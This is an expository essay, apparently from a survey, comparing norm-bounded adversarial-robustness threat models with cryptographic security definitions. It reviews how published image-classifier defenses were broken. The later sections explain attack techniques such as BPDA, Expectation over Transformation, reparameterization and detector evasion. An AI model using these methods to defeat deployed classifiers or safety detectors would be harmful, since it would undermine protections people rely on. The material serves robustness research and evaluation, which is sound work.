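*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest in which teams entered 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defenses. For each batch of 100 images, the organizers randomly picked an ℓ∞ budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 levels out of 255. They ran every attack, trimmed any change that exceeded the budget, and passed the results to every defense. An untargeted attack earned a point for each wrong label, and a defense earned one for each correct label.

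The ranking thus depended on average performance against all opponents. The winning defense labeled 95.3% of the altered images correctly on average, but only 11.8% under the most effective attack against it. The defense with the best worst-case result, 53.6%, finished 24th. The contest used the norm bound but not the worst-case measure that normally goes with it, so part of the fault lay in the scoring. Applying the norm-bounded threat model more strictly would have produced a different winner.

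Later contests still used norms. *CAAD 2018* (2018) describes one with the same ℓ∞ range of 4 to 16. In *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) objected that attackers in the 2017 contest could not query the defenses, which made defending much easier. Their own contest allowed attackers up to 1,000 queries per image and scored each model by the median ℓ2 size of the smallest changes that fooled it.

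Some researchers clearly did tailor their work to the contest's scoring. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), the winning team trained its defense on 14 kinds of attack, all with the contest's maximum perturbation budget of 16. Within months of the contest, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) copied the contest's way of choosing budgets and reported a success rate of 73.0% against leading defenses and official baselines, 6.6 points higher than the winning attack.

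The contest's conventions also lasted. The winning untargeted attack, described in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), took ten steps with a decay factor of 1.0, which sets how much each step carries over from earlier ones. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) used the same two settings on 1,000 images from the contest and the contest's largest budget, 16/255. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) did the same eight years after the contest.

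But the contest can't be why the field first adopted norm bounds. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used an ℓ∞ bound in 2014. Brendel and colleagues found 11 papers on adversarial examples in Google Scholar for 2014, 64 for 2015, 167 for 2016 and 612 for 2017. The contest was announced in May 2017 and ended that October, so it may have inspired some of the 2017 papers but none of the earlier growth.

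*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), a benchmark for attacks that carry over from one model to another, did not keep the contest's settings. It used 5,000 ImageNet images and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but still measured changes by ℓp norms, which it called popular.

The evidence supports a limited version of the charge. The contest gave research on transferable attacks a standard set of images, a limit on perturbation size and a baseline to beat, and some of that work was still using them in 2025. But the evidence doesn't show that norm bounds would have been less popular without the contest, or that the same researchers would otherwise have studied phishing or malware. Such studies did remain rare. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defenses published at leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found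 that 63% ran their tests on images while only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection. However, image collections are easy to obtain and score, which could explain much of this difference even without the contest.

### Agreement on the need for a definition

The critics still want threat models. Gilmer and colleagues ask for well-defined, nontrivial ones, where nontrivial means that no practical attack or defense always succeeds. They suggest that clearer rules could have prevented some of the repeated failures of methods for detecting adversarial examples, since many papers left open whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Apruzzese and colleagues also want precise threat models, but ones that cover the whole system and the attacker's costs. Raff and colleagues call for better benchmark threat models, but they also defend laboratory research on attacks as a way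 to find out what models have learned and why.

Gilmer and colleagues grant that quantifiable rules helped follow-up research. They also print Goodfellow's objections alongside their own argument, including a footnote that defends studying small changes as basic research that may later matter for security.

The two sides therefore disagree about which attacker to define, and the critics' preferred attackers are harder to define precisely. A computer can easily check whether any pixel has changed by more than 8 levels. Gilmer and colleagues know of no obvious function that decides whether a picture still has the same content, and some of the best available measures of similarity rely on neural networks, which are the kind of system that needs testing. As a stopgap, they suggest choosing several families of changes that people agree preserve the content, keeping some of them out of training,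 and testing the finished defense on those.

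## Whether the comparison with cryptography holds

Cryptography has already made the change that advocates of precise threat models want for adversarial robustness. Rogaway (2004) writes in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* that before 1982 cryptographers proposed schemes and attacked them, and the only reason to trust a scheme was that smart people had failed to break it. Most claims of adversarial robustness still rest on the same kind of evidence. This history supports the advocates' case only if a norm bound serves the same purpose as a cryptographic definition.

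### Goldwasser and Micali's definition of privacy

In 1982, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali gave a mathematical definition of message privacy, the classical goal of encryption. They proved it equivalent to several definitions that looked very different. They then described an encryption scheme and proved that it met the definition, assuming that a certain computation is hard.

Their proof was a reduction, which is a way to turn any successful attack on the scheme into a method for doing the hard computation. So if nobody can do the computation, nobody can break the scheme in the sense of the definition.

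The definition also changed what people expected from encryption. A scheme that always turns the same message into the same ciphertext lets an eavesdropper see when the sender repeats a message, even without being able to read it. Goldwasser and Micali therefore required encryption to use randomness. Rogaway estimated that by 2004 about half the papers at the leading cryptography conferences followed their pattern of definition, scheme and proof. Rogaway, who has spent a career on definitions, admits to simplifying the history, since other researchers were doing similar work at nearly the same time.

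### A game for random-looking bits

Rogaway's main example is the pseudorandom generator, a function G that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer one that should look random. It might turn 100 bits into 200, for example. "Looks random" is too vague to test, so cryptographers replace it with a security game, a formal contest whose rules define when a scheme is secure.

The attacker in this game is an algorithm D, called a distinguisher. It can press a button as many times as it needs and receives a 200-bit string each time. There are two versions of the game:

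- In game 1, each press draws a new random seed s and returns G(s).
- In game 0, each press returns 200 new random bits.

D has to work out which game it is in. It outputs 1 for game 1 and 0 for game 0. Its advantage is

Adv(D) = Pr[D outputs 1 in game 1] − Pr[D outputs 1 in game 0]

The subtraction removes any credit for guessing. A distinguisher that flips a coin scores ½ − ½ = 0, and one that always outputs 1 scores 1 − 1 = 0.

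A generator that ignores its seed and always returns 200 zeros has the right form, since it turns 100 bits into 200, but it is useless. A distinguisher can press the button once and output 1 if every bit is zero. It then outputs 1 every time in game 1 and with probability 2^−200 in game 0, so its advantage is 1 − 2^−200, which is almost exactly 1. Rogaway concludes that a definition should first specify what kind of object a generator is, and only then measure how good it is.

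No generator can withstand an attacker with unlimited time. Such an attacker can run G on all 2^100 seeds, list the results, and check whether the string it received is on the list. A truly random string is on the list with probability at most 2^−100, so this attacker's advantage is at least 1 − 2^−100. But building the list takes 2^100 steps, which nobody can carry out. The definition therefore has to limit the attacker's effort.

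Cryptographers assess a generator's security in two ways. In the older, asymptotic approach, a generator is secure if every attacker running in polynomial time has a negligible advantage. An advantage is negligible if, as the seed length n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other such fraction. In the concrete approach, which Rogaway and Mihir Bellare popularized, cryptographers report each attacker's advantage and leave users to decide how much is acceptable.

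### Robustness written as a game

The norm-bounded threat model fits the same format. Critics of norm bounds helped introduce the idea, since *SoK* (2024), a survey of what attackers know, lists Gilmer and colleagues among the first to present adversarial examples as a security game. For a model f and a budget ε, the game runs as follows:

1. The challenger draws an image x with correct label y at random and gives both to the attacker, along with the model.
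2. The attacker returns an image x′.
3. The attacker wins if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

Consider the best possible attacker. If some allowed change makes the model misclassify the image, this attacker returns the changed image and wins. If no allowed change does, every attacker loses. The best attacker thus wins on exactly those images that are not robust, so

highest chance of winning = 1 − robust accuracy

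An attacker who returns the image unchanged still wins whenever the model misclassifies the original, so the chance of winning overstates the attacker's advantage in the cryptographic sense. If we subtract those wins, as we subtract lucky guesses in the generator game, the advantage equals clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. For example, the twenty-step attack on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues won on 54.2% of images, but the network misclassified 12.7% without any attack, so the advantage was 41.5 percentage points.

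A useless model can score well on advantage alone, though. An attacker has zero advantage against a classifier that gives every image the same label, because no change to an image alters the output. Cryptographers avoid this problem by separately requiring that decryption recover the original message. Robust accuracy avoids it by counting ordinary errors as wins for the attacker, who would therefore beat this classifier 90% of the time with ten equally common classes.

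The norm-bounded game is harder on the defender than the generator game in one respect. It puts no limit on the attacker's computing time, so an adversarial example counts against the model even if nobody could ever find it. No pseudorandom generator would be secure against an attacker with unlimited computing time.

### Attackers who are too strong or too weak

Cryptographers often assume an attacker with more power than a real one would have. The standard security definition for a block cipher is an example. A block cipher, such as AES, scrambles blocks of fixed size under a secret key. The attacker may ask for the encryption of any block and may choose each request after seeing earlier answers. To win, the attacker only has to tell the cipher apart from a random rearrangement of all possible blocks, and doesn't need to learn the key or decrypt anything.

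In *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions* (2012), Rogaway calls the block-cipher game a thought experiment and acknowledges that few real attackers have the freedom it allows. But ciphers such as AES seem to meet the game's definition of security, and cryptographers can use that definition to prove larger constructions secure, which they have not managed with weaker ones. Rogaway therefore recommends simple, pessimistic definitions for basic building blocks, even when a more complicated definition would be more realistic.

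This pessimistic definition is useful because a cipher that meets it also resists attackers with harder goals. If someone could recover the key, a distinguisher could run that attack, encrypt a few new blocks with the recovered key, and output 1 if the results match the outputs it observes. They would match for the real cipher whenever the key was right, and almost never for a random rearrangement. A successful and feasible key-recovery attack would therefore yield a successful and feasible distinguisher, which the definition rules out.

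Norm-bounded robustness offers this benefit only in part, because its rules err in both directions.

| Rule | Norm-bounded attacker | Compared with most real attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | knows the model, its weights and the defense | stronger |
| Computing time | unlimited | stronger |
| Goal | any wrong label | stronger, since the goal is easier |
| Starting input | an image drawn at random | weaker, if real attackers choose their own |
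| Changes | at most ε | much weaker |

A model that meets the definition is also safe from attackers who know less, have less computing time or need one particular wrong label, if they face the same random inputs and stay within ε. The guarantee doesn't cover a phisher who crops a logo or a spammer who writes a new message. This is the most serious weakness in the comparison, since cryptographers usually accept an unrealistic attacker because realistic ones can do less.

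Cryptographic games also restrict the attacker's moves, and defenders of norm bounds could point to this. In the block-cipher game, for example, the attacker can't open the device and read the key. But a device can enforce at least some of these rules, such as accepting only blocks of the right size, while a classifier can't enforce a norm bound. It receives x′ without x, so it can't check how far apart they are, and the attacker has to keep to the limit voluntarily.

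### How often the attacker wins

The numbers also differ enormously. Rogaway (2016), in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, gives an example involving message authentication codes. These are short tags that let someone who shares a secret key with the sender check where a message came from. Bellare, Joe Kilian and Rogaway studied a common way of computing the tags with a block cipher. For messages of equal length, they proved that

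chance of forging a tag ≤ advantage against the cipher + 2m²q²/2^n

where m is the number of blocks in a message, q is the number of messages whose tags the attacker sees, and n is the block size in bits. With AES, n is 128. A billion messages of one kilobyte each make q about 2^30 and m equal to 64, or 2^6. The last term is then 2 × 2^12 × 2^60 / 2^128 = 2^−55, or about one in 36 quadrillion.

Attacks on the network of Mądry and colleagues succeeded more than half the time. An attacker who tried ten independently drawn images would have a probability above 99.9% of succeeding on at least one. Later defenses have done better, but attacks still succeed on a sizable share of images. Even a model that perfectly resisted small changes would still make ordinary errors that an attacker could exploit, whereas a working cipher always decrypts correctly.

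Because of this gap, such models can't be called secure in the usual cryptographic sense. The measurement is still meaningful because the concrete approach sets no threshold for security. Under that approach, a model that attackers can fool on 40% of images is better than one they can fool on 54%, and potential users can judge whether either risk is acceptable.

### Missing reductions and changing assumptions

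The bound on forged tags comes from a reduction. Apart from a tiny term, the risk of forgery is no greater than the risk that someone breaks AES, which many people have tried to do. By contrast, the robust accuracy of adversarial training is an estimate from the best attacks so far, and no theorem shows that a better attack would require solving a hard problem.

Certified defenses come with proofs that are in one way stronger than cryptographic proofs. The proofs don't assume that any computation is hard, so within the perturbation budget they hold even against attackers with unlimited time.

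*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) defines robust learning as a game between a challenger and an attacker, and considers whether a classifier could be safe because adversarial examples exist but are computationally too hard to find. This can't work for every task. As the paper notes, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had already shown that adversarial examples can be easy to find when an input's features vary independently and the attacker is limited in how many of them it may change.

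*A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019) considers a server that may refuse to answer suspicious queries. The server is secure if no attacker can find a misclassified input within a set amount of computing time. The paper uses proof techniques from cryptography to guarantee this, but only against black-box attackers.

Computational hardness can also work against the defender. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, constructed a classification task with a highly robust solution that tolerates changes about as large as the inputs themselves. They proved that the task is computationally hard to learn under a standard cryptographic assumption, so a robust classifier can exist even when finding one is impractical.

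All such results depend on assumptions that could turn out to be false, and one famous assumption fell in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula built from three-part clauses can be made true. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero, where n is the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time, as Lance Fortnow explained on the blog Computational Complexity, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is roughly 2 to the power of

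n × log log n / √(log n)

up to a constant factor in the exponent. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reached the same conclusion with a method that also counts the solutions.

The refutation does not affect the hardness results about neural networks. The proofs by Katz and colleagues and by Weng and colleagues that verification is difficult require at most that P differ from NP, which is still an open question. Pseudorandom generators need to resist only polynomial-time attackers, and the new algorithm takes far longer than polynomial time. Its exponent at a million variables is still about 0.97n, using base-2 logarithms and leaving out the unknown constant. Fortnow adds that the algorithm brings no improvement for some other NP problems, such as the traveling salesman problem.

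Lattice problems need more caution. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), Aaronson wrote that two of them, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, no longer count as hard for quantum computers. Some encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on these problems. Anthropic's AI had found a much faster quantum algorithm for them, though it seems too slow to use in practice. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (2026), Smart had ChatGPT work out how the 3-SAT method might carry over to some related problems on ordinary computers. The result depends on several unproved conditions, and Smart disclaims any practical attack. Knodel pointed out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026) that weakening a hardness assumption doesn't necessarily break the encryption in use. But any robustness guarantee that relied on one of these lattice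 problems would need to be reassessed.

### The dispute over proofs within cryptography

Cryptographers disagree about how much their proofs are worth. In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), Koblitz and Menezes argued that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics "is often of limited relevance" to the security of encryption and frequently produces misleading papers. Their later review, *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019), calls provable security an oxymoron. They worry that the word "proof" creates a false sense of security and discourages people from looking for weaknesses. They still find proofs useful for making researchers be precise and for ruling out whole classes of attack, so that testers can concentrate on the rest.

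Bluetooth is one of their examples. In 2009, Lindell published a security proof for the method two Bluetooth devices use to agree on a secret key. The devices exchange points on a curve, each with an x and a y coordinate, and the owner confirms that both screens show the same six-digit number. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann found an attack that worked on every Bluetooth implementation. The six-digit number depended only on the x coordinates, so an attacker between the devices could set both y coordinates to zero without the owner noticing. In a quarter of attempts, both devices then ended up with zero as their key. Lindell's proof missed this because it assumed that the check covered the whole of each point.

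The history of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, bears more directly on norm bounds. In 2001, Krawczyk proved that TLS's way of combining encryption with authentication was secure, but the proof left out padding, the filler that brings a message up to a full block. Two years later, attackers showed that they could send altered ciphertexts, time the server's rejections, and work out parts of the original message. Engineers changed the protocol in 2006, and in 2011 researchers proved the new version secure on the assumption that rejections reveal nothing about their cause. In 2013, a subtler timing attack showed that rejections could still reveal their cause. TLS 1.3 dropped this mode of encryption in 2018.

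These cases weaken the claim that cryptographic definitions always err on the side of caution. A definition can give the attacker great power over the inputs and outputs it describes, yet miss an attacker who measures how long the computation takes. Norm bounds are still worse, because they leave out an attacker who submits a different picture, which is the normal way to use a classifier. The timing attacks took skill and exploited something the designers had overlooked.

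Goldreich (2006) replied to Koblitz and Menezes in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, calling their view "utterly wrong". Goldreich, who had written dozens of articles of the kind they criticized, argued that rigor matters more in cryptography than anywhere else because attackers deliberately create situations the designer didn't expect. Goldreich concluded that designers should make assumptions only about an attacker's computing power, not its strategy.

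Goldreich also argued that the advance of the 1980s lay in what researchers proved, rather than in their use of proofs. Some textbooks, for example, had defined encryption as secure if nobody can find the key. A scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted meets that definition. Another early definition required only that nobody can recover the whole message, so a scheme that encrypts just the second half could pass. Designers had proved real schemes secure under inadequate definitions like these, and attackers later broke the schemes. Goldreich blamed the definitions and was amazed that some people blamed the proofs.

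Goldreich's argument supports precise threat models but counts against norm bounds. A norm bound of 8/255 is an assumption about what the attacker will submit, which is the kind of assumption Goldreich rejects. A certificate for that bound could be valid and still not show that the model is secure, much as a proof that nobody can find a key does not show that a cipher is secure if the cipher never uses the key.

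### What a definition is worth without a proof

The defenders' best reply is Rogaway's argument that a definition can be valuable even if nobody proves a theorem with it, because it helps people understand what they are talking about and find attacks. In 2001, the US National Security Agency proposed Dual Counter Mode, an encryption method meant to keep messages private and safe from forgery. Rogaway, who claims no special skill at breaking ciphers, broke it in less than a day, and Donescu, Gligor and Wagner broke it just as promptly. Rogaway's later essay *An Obsession with Definitions* (2019) gives his time as minutes.

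Rogaway believes the difference was knowing the definition of authenticated encryption, which researchers had worked out only the year before. The definition specified the rules and the goal, so an attacker could search for moves that obeyed the rules and still defeated the goal. This is one expert's explanation of his own success, but the mechanism is plausible, and it requires neither a hard problem nor a negligible advantage. The norm-bounded game is at least as explicit as that definition, since a computer can check both the distance and the label.

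However, Rogaway also thinks definitions shape a field, for better or worse. Early cryptographic definitions were asymptotic because the people who wrote them came from a branch of theory that ignored exact running times. Researchers then favored broad relationships between abstract objects over efficient schemes, and theorists and practitioners drifted apart. When Bellare and Rogaway wanted more practical research, they switched to concrete security. Rogaway advises anyone who wants to change the character of a field to change its definitions, and the critics of norm bounds are asking for much the same thing.

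A definition's popularity is weak evidence that it is good. In 2012, Fleischmann, Forler and Lucks proposed a security definition for schemes that encrypt long messages piece by piece, without first reading them to the end. It was supposed to limit the damage when a user mistakenly repeats a value meant for a single use. By 2014, twelve entries in an international encryption competition claimed to satisfy it. The following year, Rogaway and colleagues listed five faults in the definition. One was that it allowed an attacker who could choose the start of a message to recover a secret at the end with few requests. Rogaway has also complained that researchers worry too little about definitions whose goal is "nearly pointless".

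In this episode, as in the critics' account of norm-bounded competitions, many teams worked toward a target that didn't match what users needed. But because the 2012 definition was exact, its critics could say precisely where it failed and write a replacement that lets the user choose the size of the pieces. Rogaway calls definitions "fundamentally fictions" and recommends studying their consequences closely without mistaking them for the thing people care about. Goodfellow similarly describes norm bounds as the fruit fly of the field.

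### A general security game for AI

In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (March 2026), Villa, Kohno and colleagues tried to give AI systems the kind of foundation that cryptography has. They describe chatbots, classifiers and agents as examples of one object, the AIOracle, which has two procedures. LEARN turns a collection of data into a model, and INFER uses the model and context to answer a prompt.

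Two games measure how good an AIOracle is. The completeness game has no attacker and tests whether the system behaves as intended. It corresponds to the requirement in cryptography that decryption recover the message, or to clean accuracy in machine learning. In the security game, a list of settings specifies what the attacker can do, such as see the model, plant training data or insert text into the context. A yes-or-no test, φ, determines whether a result is acceptable. It can combine several conditions, such as φ₁ for helpfulness and φ₂ for harmlessness, and a result must meet all of them to pass.

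This attacker is much less restricted than the norm-bounded one, and Villa and colleagues prove some general results. They show that existing approaches to keeping training data confidential conflict with completeness, so they recommend leaving private data out of training or giving only authorized users access to the results. They also prove that designers can split the objective into parts, handle each with a separate module, and combine the guarantees.

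The difficulty is specifying φ. Villa and colleagues write that for systems with many purposes, no algorithm can define what makes an answer correct or useful. Their example is an assistant that is asked "what is my next meeting?" and replies that it is the one after the current meeting, which is correct but useless. Their theorems can assume that φ exists, but anyone measuring a real system has to supply it, a difficulty the norm-bounded game doesn't have.

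## Whether precise claims made it possible to refute broken defenses

A computer can score the norm-bounded game, so anyone who doubts a published defense can try to beat it and show others the result. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later work showed to be ineffective. Supporters of precise threat models can take this record as evidence that exact claims let researchers catch mistakes. But the record also shows that precision did not stop researchers from making false claims, often for the same reason.

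### Obfuscated gradients

A gradient attack follows the slope of the loss, so it fails if the slope is missing or points the wrong way. Athalye and colleagues call this obfuscated gradients when the design of the defense causes it. The adversarial examples still exist, but the attack can't find them. Brendel and colleagues wrote that most attacks fail because of side effects of this kind. Athalye and colleagues described three kinds of obfuscated gradients and developed a method to overcome each.

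Shattered gradients occur when a defense includes a step with no useful slope, such as rounding. Suppose a defense rounds every color value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image, and the attacker may change each value by at most 0.03. A value of 0.43 reaches the classifier as 0.4. Raising it to 0.44 doesn't change the classifier's input, so the slope is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow.

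An attacker can get around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image through the whole defense, rounding included, but computes the gradient as if rounding left each value unchanged. If this gradient shows that the classifier's loss rises with brightness near 0.4, the attacker raises the pixel to 0.46, which the defense rounds to 0.5. The classifier now receives a change of 0.1, more than three times the 0.03 the attacker is allowed. Raising a value by 0.03 changes the rounded result for only about 30% of possible values, but a photograph has so many pixels that the attacker can still change many of them this way.

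Stochastic gradients come from defenses that draw new random numbers for every input. Xie and colleagues resized each picture at random and placed it at a random position in a larger frame, which allows 12,528 combinations. The gradient for one combination may be wrong for the next. If three draws give gradients of +3, −1 and +1 for the same pixel, an attacker who uses only the second draw will darken the pixel, although the average is +1 and brightening it is better. Athalye and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over several draws at each step, a method called Expectation over Transformation.

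An attacker doesn't need to try every combination of the defense's random choices, because an image that fools the classifier under a moderate number of combinations usually fools it under the rest. Xie and colleagues had dismissed an attack on a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible", but averaging over a sample of combinations reduced the defense's accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier erred ten times out of ten.

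Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defense puts the image through a long loop before classifying it, for example to replace it with a similar image that looks more like the training data. Each pass through the loop multiplies the gradient by some factor, so after many passes the gradient can be too small or too large to be of much use to an attack. After 100 passes, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the gradient to about 0.00003 of its original size, and a factor of 1.1 makes it almost 14,000 times larger.

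Reparameterization avoids the loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged. If g is the loop, the attacker looks for a function h such that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z, writes the image as h(z), and adjusts z instead of the pixels. The gradient then passes only through h and the classifier.

### The ICLR 2018 defenses

Athalye and colleagues tested these techniques on defenses in papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). In a talk about the work, they counted thirteen defense papers at the conference. They studied the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of these relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly, each under the threat model its authors had stated.

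The size of the errors is clearest where the original evaluation and the new attack can be compared directly.

| Defense | Method | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns each color value into a row of 1s and 0s | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | the same, trained on altered images | 80% | 30% |
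| Input transformations | for example, rebuilds the image from patches of clean ones | over 60% | 0% |
| Randomization | resizes and repositions the image at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | replaces the image with a more typical one nearby | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each color value with a string of bits. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, so small changes to the value usually leave the code unchanged. Its designers built a special attack for these codes and trained the network against it. Athalye and colleagues instead used BPDA with a smooth version of the encoding, and accuracy fell to 30%. Ordinary adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50% at the same perturbation budget, so the designers had made a robust method worse by training against an attack that was too weak.

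The techniques didn't match the defenses as neatly as the three categories suggest. PixelDefend has vanishing gradients, but Athalye and colleagues beat it with BPDA. They used reparameterization on Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one that an image generator can produce. This showed that adversarial examples exist among the generator's own images, so the defense would have failed even with a perfect search for the closest image. The imperfect search it actually used disturbed those examples. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded only 45% of the time, so Athalye and colleagues count this defense as partly broken.

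The count also includes a detection method by Ma and colleagues, who said they did not intend it as a defense but argued that it was hard to evade.

Two defenses survived, and both used adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy at the usual perturbation budget, close to their own measurement. Na and colleagues had claimed only 16% at half that budget, where the network of Mądry and colleagues was over 70% accurate. According to Athalye and colleagues, the claim was so low because Na and colleagues had correctly run a strong attack on their own defense. All nine papers had made testable claims, but in these two the defenders had already done much of the testing that an attacker would do.

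### An error in the refutation

One of the six defenses reported as broken had not been. Athalye and colleagues reported reducing the accuracy of Stochastic Activation Pruning, which switches off randomly chosen units in a network, to 0%. More than two years later, *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) reported that the attack had been run on a faulty copy of the defense. Carlini had written that copy, and Dhillon had led the work on the original defense.

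The original method averages the network's output over many random draws, a step Carlini's copy left out. To reach the reported accuracy of about 83% on clean images, the copy had to draw twice as many units as the defense paper prescribed, which weakened the defense. Once Dhillon and Carlini corrected this, the old attack no longer worked. It produced the label the attacker wanted less than half the time, even after more than 10,000 steps.

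Dhillon and Carlini then tried images made to fool the undefended network, and these succeeded 70% of the time. An attack that ignored the defense did better than one aimed at it, which suggested that the defense was masking gradients. They fixed the attack by running each image through the pruned network but taking the gradient from the unpruned one, and accuracy fell to 0.1%.

The defense was as weak as Athalye and colleagues had thought, but their evidence for this was invalid. The stated budget made it possible to retest the attack and determine how weak the defense was, but it had not revealed the mistake. Dhillon and Carlini write that nobody would have found the mistake unless both teams had released their code.

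### The MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges

Mądry's group had invited others to attack its networks before the ICLR results came out. *MNIST challenge* (2017) provided the training code and architecture of a network that classifies handwritten digits. It allowed attackers to change each pixel by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. Contestants sent in altered versions of all 10,000 test images, and a script checked that the changes were within the limit and counted the network's errors.

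The group kept the weights secret at first but published a digital fingerprint of the file, so that anyone could later confirm the group had not swapped in a different model. While the weights were secret, the best attack reduced the network's accuracy to 92.76%. The group released the weights in October 2017 and opened a second leaderboard for white-box attacks in November. Its own strongest entry took 100 gradient steps from each of 50 random starting points and reduced accuracy to 89.62%.

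Over the next four years, researchers submitted twelve attacks that did better than this. The best, from August 2021, left accuracy at 88.00%. That was only 1.62 percentage points below the group's own estimate, whereas most of the ICLR claims fell by tens of points as soon as someone tried a suitable attack. The group stopped accepting entries in May 2022. *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017) followed the same format, with the weights released in December 2017.

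The MNIST result is good evidence that a claim about a fixed budget can be true, but it is not proof, since a better attack could still be found. It also does not cover larger changes, such as the altered backgrounds that defeated this defense.

### Checks that expose a faulty attack

A defender can also find many evaluation errors without inventing a new attack, by looking for warning signs such as hardness inversion, where a stronger attacker seems to do worse.

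| Check | Reason | Does it need a numerical budget? |
|---|---|---|
| An unlimited budget defeats the model | the attacker can replace a cat with a dog | yes |
| A larger budget never raises accuracy | every change allowed before is still allowed | yes |
| Random changes find nothing that a gradient attack missed | the gradient attack searches the same region deliberately | yes |
| A white-box attack does at least as well as a black-box one | the attacker can ignore the extra information | no |
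| Many steps do at least as well as one | the attacker can stop after the first step | no |

The first check counts "dog" as an error because the norm-bounded game scores answers against the original label. This holds even though a good classifier ought to call the new picture a dog. If a classifier is 60% accurate at 8/255 and still 55% accurate when the attacker may change anything, the attack must be faulty and the 60% can't be trusted, unless the classifier gives every image the same label.

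Some claims can also be ruled out from their budget alone. For a typical MNIST digit, the most similar image of a different digit is less than 9 away in ℓ2 distance. Carlini and colleagues point out that no defense can be robust beyond that distance, because the attacker could submit the other digit.

Carlini and colleagues also ask researchers to combine attacks image by image. Suppose one attack fools a model on images 1 to 4 out of ten, and another fools it on images 4 to 7. Each attack alone leaves the model 60% accurate, but an attacker using both succeeds on seven images, so robust accuracy is at most 30%. Combining the results this way is valid only if both attacks stay within the same limit.

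These checks could have prevented at least one false claim. The evaluation of thermometer encoding with adversarial training reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples made for a different network, so the attacker with less information did better. Athalye and colleagues noticed this inconsistency in the defense paper's results before running their own attacks.

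*Auto-ART* (2026) automates checks of this kind for image classifiers, and its developers ran it on ten models from the RobustBench leaderboard. One setting is a 0.15 threshold for the discrepancy between white-box and black-box results. If the tool measures this as a difference in accuracy, the 13-point gap for thermometer encoding would have been just too small to trigger a warning. A lower threshold would catch more faulty evaluations but could also flag sound ones, since a good attack may fail on a few images where another succeeds.

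Passing every check doesn't show that a defense works. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient. They expect some useless defenses to satisfy all of it and note that some of the strongest defenses, including the one from Mądry and colleagues, do not. A check can show that an attack was too weak, but the evaluator still has to build a stronger one.

### Thirteen more defenses in 2020

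Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that almost no defense papers included tests against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by the time of their study. They wanted to know whether this change in testing had produced better defenses.

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" examined thirteen defenses from three leading machine-learning conferences and circumvented all of them. According to Carlini, all but three of the thirteen papers had attempted an adaptive attack. The sample wasn't random, since the team looked for variety and took only one defense where several used the same idea. But the team reported every defense it had initially selected, so the result doesn't come from leaving out defenses that held up.

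Some of the defenses failed for a reason that was already known. k-Winners-Take-All keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and replaces the others with zero. If four units produce 5, 3, 2.9 and 1, and k is 2, the layer passes on 5, 3, 0 and 0. A slight change to the image that raises the third output to 3.1 turns this into 5, 0, 3.1 and 0. These jumps destroy the gradient, and the method's designers introduced them for that purpose. Two years earlier, Athalye and colleagues had shown that hiding gradients doesn't remove adversarial examples.

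Other papers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Some had chosen a loss function whose larger values didn't reliably bring the model closer to an error. An attack searches for the change that makes this function as large as possible, so even a perfect search could fail. Several had combined a new idea with adversarial training but trained against a weak attack, and their defenses ended up less robust than adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding had failed in the same way.

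Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the defense papers, usually just gradient descent with a better loss function. To get past methods that detect adversarial examples, for instance, they could pick an ordinary image of another class and alter the input until its internal representation in the network nearly matched that of the ordinary image. The detector then had little basis for telling the altered image from a normal one.

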